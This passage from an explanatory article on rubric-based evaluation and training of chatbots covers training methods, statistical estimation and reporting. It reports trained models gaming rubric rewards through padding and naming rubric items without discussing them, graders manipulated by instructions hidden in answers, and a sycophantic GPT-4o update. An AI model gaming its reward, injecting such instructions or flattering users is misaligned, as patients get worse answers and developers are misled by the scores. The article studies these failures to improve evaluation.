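| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted material. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The largest gain was on rubric items for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The model met 25.6% of these items before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet its safety rating fell slightly. A developer that measured safety by counting disclaimers would have reported a large improvement.

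The judges' preference without the rubrics isn't a neutral standard either. Their instructions included conciseness among the qualities to rate and ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so they will tend to penalise a model whose answers have nearly tripled in length. Patients might agree with them, but nobody asked patients or physicians to compare the answers. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the judges preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the 718 cases without a tie.

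### Collecting easy items instead of the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributed much of it to adding up the item scores. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two qualities. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific items, and appropriateness is the score on items that physicians had agreed on across cases, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The training didn't use those items.

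Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the training was repeated, more than half of the fall in appropriateness happened in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One trained model's answer had the same fault as the reply about the father. It didn't say to call 911 until after 2,165 characters. A trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for the case, one of which asks for a referral that isn't too wordy or indirect.

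Additive scoring can give a reminder to drink water as many points as a correct decision about urgency. The reminder is much easier to produce, so training favours it. Before training, the researchers tested this explanation by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Items added up | Same items, grouped |
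|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 |

When the items are added up, an answer that drops its key advice but names one more item scores about six points higher. A developer can check its own rubric for such incentives before training any model.

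Grouping the items applies conjunctive scoring within each of two to five sets of related items. This changes how much the expected reward rises when the model becomes more likely to meet one item. If the items are independent, the rates are:

additive rate = item's weight / total weight

grouped rate = (group's weight / total weight) × probability of meeting the rest of the group

With 30 equally weighted items in groups of six, the additive rate is always 1/30, or about 0.03. The grouped rate is 0.01 if the model has a 5% chance of meeting all five other items in the group, and 0.16 if it has an 80% chance. Grouping therefore gives very little credit for an isolated item and a lot for the last missing item in a group.

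Grouping didn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice, perhaps because many of the groups had already failed and had no points left to lose. Grouping improved the training results, but only partly.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Items added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Items added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
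| Items added up, with critical items tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The paper proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a short description ending with a condition for failing it, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that additive training lost.

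Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well as strict conjunctive scoring, so requiring every item to pass isn't essential. None of the three successful versions gave points for individual items.

The test with tripled weights is less conclusive. The medical rubrics typically had about 30 items, so a model could still earn plenty of easier points even when a critical item's weight was tripled.

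The evidence also supports the explanation that the rubrics left something out. The researchers added an item to the additive rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Adding the item to the rewritten groups raised the score to 43.1. The researchers don't count the item as part of their remedy because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' items. Omission and additive scoring therefore both seem to contribute to the low score, but correcting for both still left the model below its untrained score.

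### How far the results can be trusted

Language models supplied nearly all the verdicts in both studies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did compare its main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with physicians' existing labels on other answers. The judge's agreement with the physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. But on items about complex responses its agreement was only 0.45, against 0.57 for physicians, and the trained model's long answers may be similarly hard to judge.

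The size of the loss also depends on the judge. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before additive training and 69.8 afterwards, a fall of 8 points compared with DeepSeek's 28. The evidence that appropriateness fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

In the paper, two judges also compared answers in four fields without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on added-up items, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

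| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse overall. The paper doesn't explain the improvement in writing, but part of the reason may be that naming a rubric item without discussing it earned only 1.3 points there, compared with 7.3 in medicine. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek seems to have favored the trained model's more complete answers despite their length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

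The best human evidence here favours rubric training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of annotations. These experts were judging work in their own field, and the medical comparisons had no such judges. But the experts also rated the plans against rubric items, which may have influenced their preferences, and thoroughness may benefit a research plan more than an emergency reply.

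The rubrics may also be part of the problem. Both medical studies trained models on RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an accuracy gap of about 27 percentage points between human-written and model-written rubrics. One RubricHub rubric, for a question about the age at which children commonly get an elbow injury, asks for a brief answer but also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two uses of each of two synonyms. Physicians writing rubrics for training might avoid such items.

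The trained models were small as well. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical training with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of false new credits again rose by about 25 percentage points. They trained only one model per setting, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained each main version three times, but only at 4 and 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model might meet the difficult items more easily and gain less from collecting easy ones. It might also find false passes that a judge is less likely to notice.

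### Changing the reward during training

Randomly removing rubric items is a simpler remedy than regrouping them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random selection of about 30% or 50% of the items at each training step. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining items, so their rewards stay comparable. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary gets no reward for it on steps that leave out the item "well-organized".

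Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's scores as the training signal and tracked progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures below are Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, at its peak and averaged over the last 200 of 600 training steps.

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All items kept** | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
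| **About half removed** | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing items slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Keeping every item and stopping training at the best point would have produced a better model in both fields than removing half the items and training to the end. In medicine, removing 60% of items led to a lower score late in training than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

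The evidence for a benefit is also weak because most settings had only one training run. In medicine, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with half the items removed. The late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 with all the items, so only one of the two runs showed a benefit.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores for conciseness fell while the total rubric score rose, because few items concerned conciseness. They propose a more targeted change, which sorts the items into qualities such as factual reliability and communication style and gives each quality equal influence on the training. On a benchmark of general chat, the average score late in training was 67.4 with the ordinary reward, 69.5 with half the items randomly removed and 72.5 with balanced qualities. On HealthBench, balancing scored 55.7, about the same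 as random removal, which scored 55.5 at the better of two removal rates. Xia and colleagues suggest that the medical rubrics were already more evenly balanced. The HealthBench scores measure coverage, so they don't show whether either method would restore appropriateness.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding more directly by adding precision, the share of an answer's content that is necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays low if either is low. With equal weights, an answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.3 would earn 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.45. To measure precision, the judge has to decide what is necessary for this user, which is a difficult part of judging adequacy.

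A developer could also leave the reward alone and stop training earlier. The training judge's reward can't show when to stop, because it can keep rising after the answers have begun to deteriorate. Mahmoud and colleagues found a more useful signal in the model's own probabilities. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. In all four main training runs, the two likelihoods were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal can therefore help when the judge misapplies the rubric, but it doesn't protect against the rubric's omissions, because the panel's score depends on the same rubric.

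The best medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from training without a rubric reward. The researchers trained a model to imitate a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about as high as with the rewritten groups. However, its accuracy on a medical examination fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. The published answers may also have been good more because of the model that wrote them than because of the selection. Still, the rubric was used only to choose among six finished answers, which gives a model far less opportunity to find false passes than hundreds of rounds of training on the score.

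## Deciding what a check may be used for

In the invented table of 1,000 replies, the search for an emergency number passed 60% of the inadequate ones, so it would make a poor training reward. An engineer could still use it to detect that an update had stopped the chatbot from giving the number. Under Kane's framework, each use of a check needs its own support, so a developer has to ask which of the check's errors matter for each decision.

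### What each use requires

A developer can catch regressions, changes that make a model worse, by running the same prompts before and after an update. The pass rate doesn't have to be accurate, because a check that is equally lenient both times can still reveal a drop. But the developer needs evidence that the check detects the faults an update might introduce. One way to get it is to plant such faults in good replies, for example by deleting the emergency number from some and moving the instruction to phone to the last line in others. A check that only searches for the number would detect only the deletions. Missing a regression is worse than raising a false alarm, because the regression reaches users, while the false alarm only means someone has to read a few replies. But if every update sets off false alarms, engineers will start ignoring the alarms.

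Ranking models with a check requires knowing its error rates for each model. The most serious error is reversing the models' order, which is a particular risk when they are close. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, one model was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the other, but two LLM judges' raw verdicts put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. This happened even though neither judge had shown a clear difference in how well it judged the two models. Experts should also rate both models' answers to the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports that, in six collections of machine translations, using different inputs for each system raised the variance of human comparisons by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the collection.

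Approving a release requires a limit on failures, set in advance, and evidence that the model is below it. The worst error is to approve a model that exceeds the limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that holds the chance of this error to a chosen level, such as 5%. The test first converts the limit into a failure rate on the check. Suppose the developer will accept at most 10% inadequate replies. The search fails 40% of inadequate replies and 6.7% of adequate ones, so for a chatbot exactly at the limit it would fail this share of replies:

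0.40 × 0.10 + 0.067 × 0.90 = 0.10

The search would fail 6.7% of a perfect chatbot's replies, and only 3.3 percentage points more for a barely acceptable chatbot. The test also subtracts a margin for uncertainty about the search's error rates. If the developer measured those rates on 400 replies, 160 of them inadequate, and they still hold for the new chatbot, the search must fail fewer than about 7.5% of a very large set of replies for the chatbot to be approved. That would typically require that no more than about 2.6% of the chatbot's replies be inadequate. If clinicians instead judged 400 of the new chatbot's replies, without the search, the developer could approve it with nearly 7.5% of that sample inadequate. Feng and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to improve on expert labels alone, and this search isn't accurate enough.

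No such test can detect a fault that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Before launch, the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a small user trial. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Testers may feel uneasy about good releases too, so one case can't show how much weight such remarks deserve. The case does support asking experts for open comments before a release and investigating any concerns that no test covers.

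A check that rewards a model in training has to remain accurate on replies the model hasn't written yet, so the developer needs to test the check on edited replies before training and have experts label new replies during training. False passes do the most harm because training makes them more common. The developer also needs a separate check for regressions.

Evidence for a regulator has to match the wording of the law, so a text search is enough to check for the lender's prescribed sentence but not to check whether a disclosure is "clear". A false pass exposes the public to harm and is usually the more serious error, but a false fail can keep a lawful product off the market, so the company needs a way to challenge the result. The evidence should also come with a statement of its limits. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 were explicit about which risks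 they covered. Yu and colleagues also recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" and not a "probability", since it applies to the particular prompts tested and doesn't predict how often harm will occur.

### Combining the check with a few expert labels

Several of these uses need an estimate of adequacy itself, but experts may have time to label only a few hundred replies. Prediction-powered inference combines their verdicts on a random sample with the check's results on a much larger set:

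estimated adequacy = adequacy in the expert sample + *w* × (pass rate in the large set − pass rate in the expert sample)

The weight *w* sets how much the check adjusts the experts' estimate. Suppose the experts find 61% of their sample adequate, and the check passes 82% of that sample but 80% of the large set. The sample probably contains slightly too many good replies. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 0.61 + (0.80 − 0.82), or 59%. With a weight of 0.5, it is 60%. The check's leniency cancels out because it affects both pass rates.

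To see how much this helps, suppose clinicians label 400 replies from the chatbot in the invented table, and the check scores so many others that its overall pass rate is almost exact. Each method then has the following standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error.

| Method | Variance per label | Standard error with 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | √(0.24 / 400) = 0.024 |
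| Plain correction (*w* = 1) | 0.28 − 0.20² = 0.24 | √(0.24 / 400) = 0.024 |
| Weighted correction (*w* = 0.5) | 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.20 | √(0.20 / 400) = 0.022 |

The plain correction is no better than the experts alone. It removes the sampling error that the check can detect but adds as much from the check's own mistakes, since the check and the clinicians differ on 28% of replies. With a weaker check it would be worse than ignoring the check. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced the weight to prevent this. The best weight is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the check's verdicts:

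*w* = (0.56 − 0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5

Without the check, experts would need to label 480 replies (0.24 / 0.20 × 400) to match the weighted result. The check therefore replaces 80 expert labels, and scoring another million replies with it wouldn't replace any more. If it had scored only the original 1,000 replies, including the 400 with labels, the best weight would be 0.3 and the result would be equivalent to only about 444 expert labels.

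A check with a correlation of 0.41 can thus help the experts only a little and can't replace them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of labels a check saves is roughly the square of its correlation with the experts' verdicts. Here that is 0.41², or about 17%.

| Correlation with the experts | What 400 labels are worth with the check |
|---|---|
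| 0.20 | 417 |
| 0.41 | 480 |
| 0.60 | 625 |
| 0.80 | 1,111 |
| 0.90 | 2,105 |

Capable models can be weak checks too. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of people's choices in 39,716 comparisons between answers. If the choices were evenly balanced, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which would reduce the number of labels needed by about 13%. For the newest models, there may be no judge that is clearly better than the model under test. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that a judge only as accurate as the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed.

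Combining automated scores with human scores gives a reliable margin of error, which automated scores alone lack, even when it saves only a little human scoring. When Gao and colleagues compared translation systems using only an LLM-based metric, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Adding human scores raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human scores alone.

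The developer could instead estimate adequacy from the check's error rates, using the formula from Lee and colleagues. With the same 400 labels, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.055, more than twice that of the experts alone. The error is larger because dividing by TPR − FPR triples any error in the numerator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the plain correction is more precise than this method in large samples. The error rates are still worth reporting, since they show how the check fails.

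Prediction-powered inference needs experts to label a random sample of the tested model's replies, so a new model needs new labels. It estimates what the experts would say about every reply, so it reproduces any mistakes they share. It can't make up for a very poor judge either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted method restored the correct order of the two models but put the leader 13 to 15 points ahead, when the true lead was 4.8.

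### Dividing the work between rules and experts

An estimate of overall adequacy doesn't correct any individual reply. Developers can also combine rules and experts in the evaluation itself. The table compares four designs using the 1,000 invented replies.

| Design | Expert work | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as minimum conditions, then expert review of every pass | 800 readings | The 40 adequate replies that fail the rule never reach an expert. |
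| Conjunctive groups for requirements that can't be traded | Writing and testing the rubric items, then no routine readings | A reply can pass despite a fault that no item covers, and the judge's errors accumulate across the group. |
| Pairwise expert comparison with one rival chatbot | 1,000 comparisons | The preferred reply may still be inadequate. |
| Expert audit of a random quarter of the passes | 200 readings | About 180 of the 240 false passes remain, as do all 40 false fails. |

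Screening replies with minimum conditions saves little work here because most replies pass. It is more useful when an easily checked rule can reject most outputs, but the rule must be one that every adequate reply satisfies. A reply can be adequate without containing the emergency number, so that rule doesn't qualify.

Conjunctive groups shift the work to the start, when the test is written. Nagl reports that each task in a Chinese legal benchmark, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. That effort is worthwhile for a test that a developer will run hundreds of times, but probably not for a single comparison.

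Pairwise comparison takes much more work as the number of models grows. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 100 prompts takes 4,500 judgements. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement. At that rate, 4,500 judgements would take more than 140 hours.

An audit takes little work but can miss rare failures. If clinicians read 200 random passes and find nothing wrong, the true share of inadequate passes could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, 100,000 passing replies to people in an emergency would include about 1,500 inadequate ones. An audit of passes also can't reveal false fails, so the developer should audit a sample of failed replies too.

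Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, suggests sending experts the cases in which an LLM judge is least certain. This directs their time to borderline replies, but it would miss cases in which the judge is confident and wrong, which Nagl considers the most important failure. A developer that uses this method should therefore also have experts review a random sample. The method doesn't always save much work, either. In a calculus examination Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined results were as accurate as human grading.

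One sensible approach to the emergency test would be to require the clinician's three essential items for a pass and to audit random samples of both passes and fails. Pairwise comparison could then help to choose between two chatbots that are both good enough.

### The case for keeping explicit rules

Overall ratings sometimes agree better with expert opinion than rubric scores do, but rules give a developer feedback it can check and act on. A developer that receives a single score of 2 out of 5 for emergency safety, whether from experts or an LLM judge, can't tell what to change or whether the rater made a mistake. If it instead fails the rule "tells the reader to phone for help at once", it can add that instruction or point to the sentence the rater missed.

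Explicit rules make it easier to treat everyone alike. German examination law requires examiners to apply their own standards equally to every script. Nagl therefore proposes that an examiner who corrects a faulty rubric item should regrade every script it affected. A safety evaluator can do the same after finding that its search terms were too narrow. An expert who becomes stricter halfway through giving overall ratings leaves no comparable record of what changed.

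These advantages don't make a points scheme necessary in every case. Nagl presents them as reasons for a design, and German law lets examiners depart from a scheme. Experts can explain an overall rating in writing so the rating can be contested, although two explanations may rest on different standards.

Publishing a rule also has drawbacks. Developers can write replies to satisfy it, and Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in answers manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks. With an LLM judge, a company can read the rule but can't see how the judge interpreted it. Nagl recommends that the judge quote the passage that earned each credit and that a program confirm the passage exists, but someone still has to decide whether the passage meets the rule.

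A rule can be bad even if it applies to everyone, so the argument for explicit rules is strongest when a verdict affects someone who is entitled to challenge it, as in an examination or a regulatory decision. It is weaker when a research team is choosing between two prototypes. In either case, the developer can keep collecting overall ratings and use them to find rules that need revision.

### A model report

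A report on a check should let readers decide whether the evidence covers their own use. Fiedler recommends giving the judge's error rates with intervals and stating what uncertainty the intervals include. The report should also say when its results expire. A developer who changes the judge must retest it, because model updates can change a judge's severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000 in a study Nagl cites. The developer can reuse the replies that experts have already labelled for this retest, but a new chatbot requires new labels.

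The invented report below is for a check that replaced the emergency search.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When an adult describes symptoms of a heart attack or stroke, a pass means that an emergency physician would expect the reply to make the reader phone for help at once. |
| Check | An LLM judge marks three essential items, and a reply passes only if it meets all three. |
| Population | 800 random replies by version 5 of the chatbot to single messages in English. The sample excludes overdoses, children and longer conversations. |
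| Experts | Six emergency physicians gave overall verdicts without seeing the check's results. |
| Agreement among experts | Three physicians rated each of 200 replies, with an average kappa of 0.70 between pairs. One physician rated each of the others. |
| False passes | 20 of 200 inadequate replies passed: 10% (95% interval 7% to 15%). |
| False fails | 42 of 600 adequate replies failed: 7% (95% interval 5% to 9%). |
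| Uncertainty | The intervals cover the sampling of replies but not errors by the physicians. |
| Supported uses | Catching regressions in the three items, and estimating adequacy together with new expert labels. |
| Unsupported uses | Approving a release without expert review, ranking other chatbots, and rewarding a model in training. |
| Changes that require a rerun on the labelled replies | A new judge model, new instructions to the judge, or new wording of an item. |
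| Changes that require new expert labels | A new version of the chatbot, training on the check, different users or languages, or new medical guidance. |
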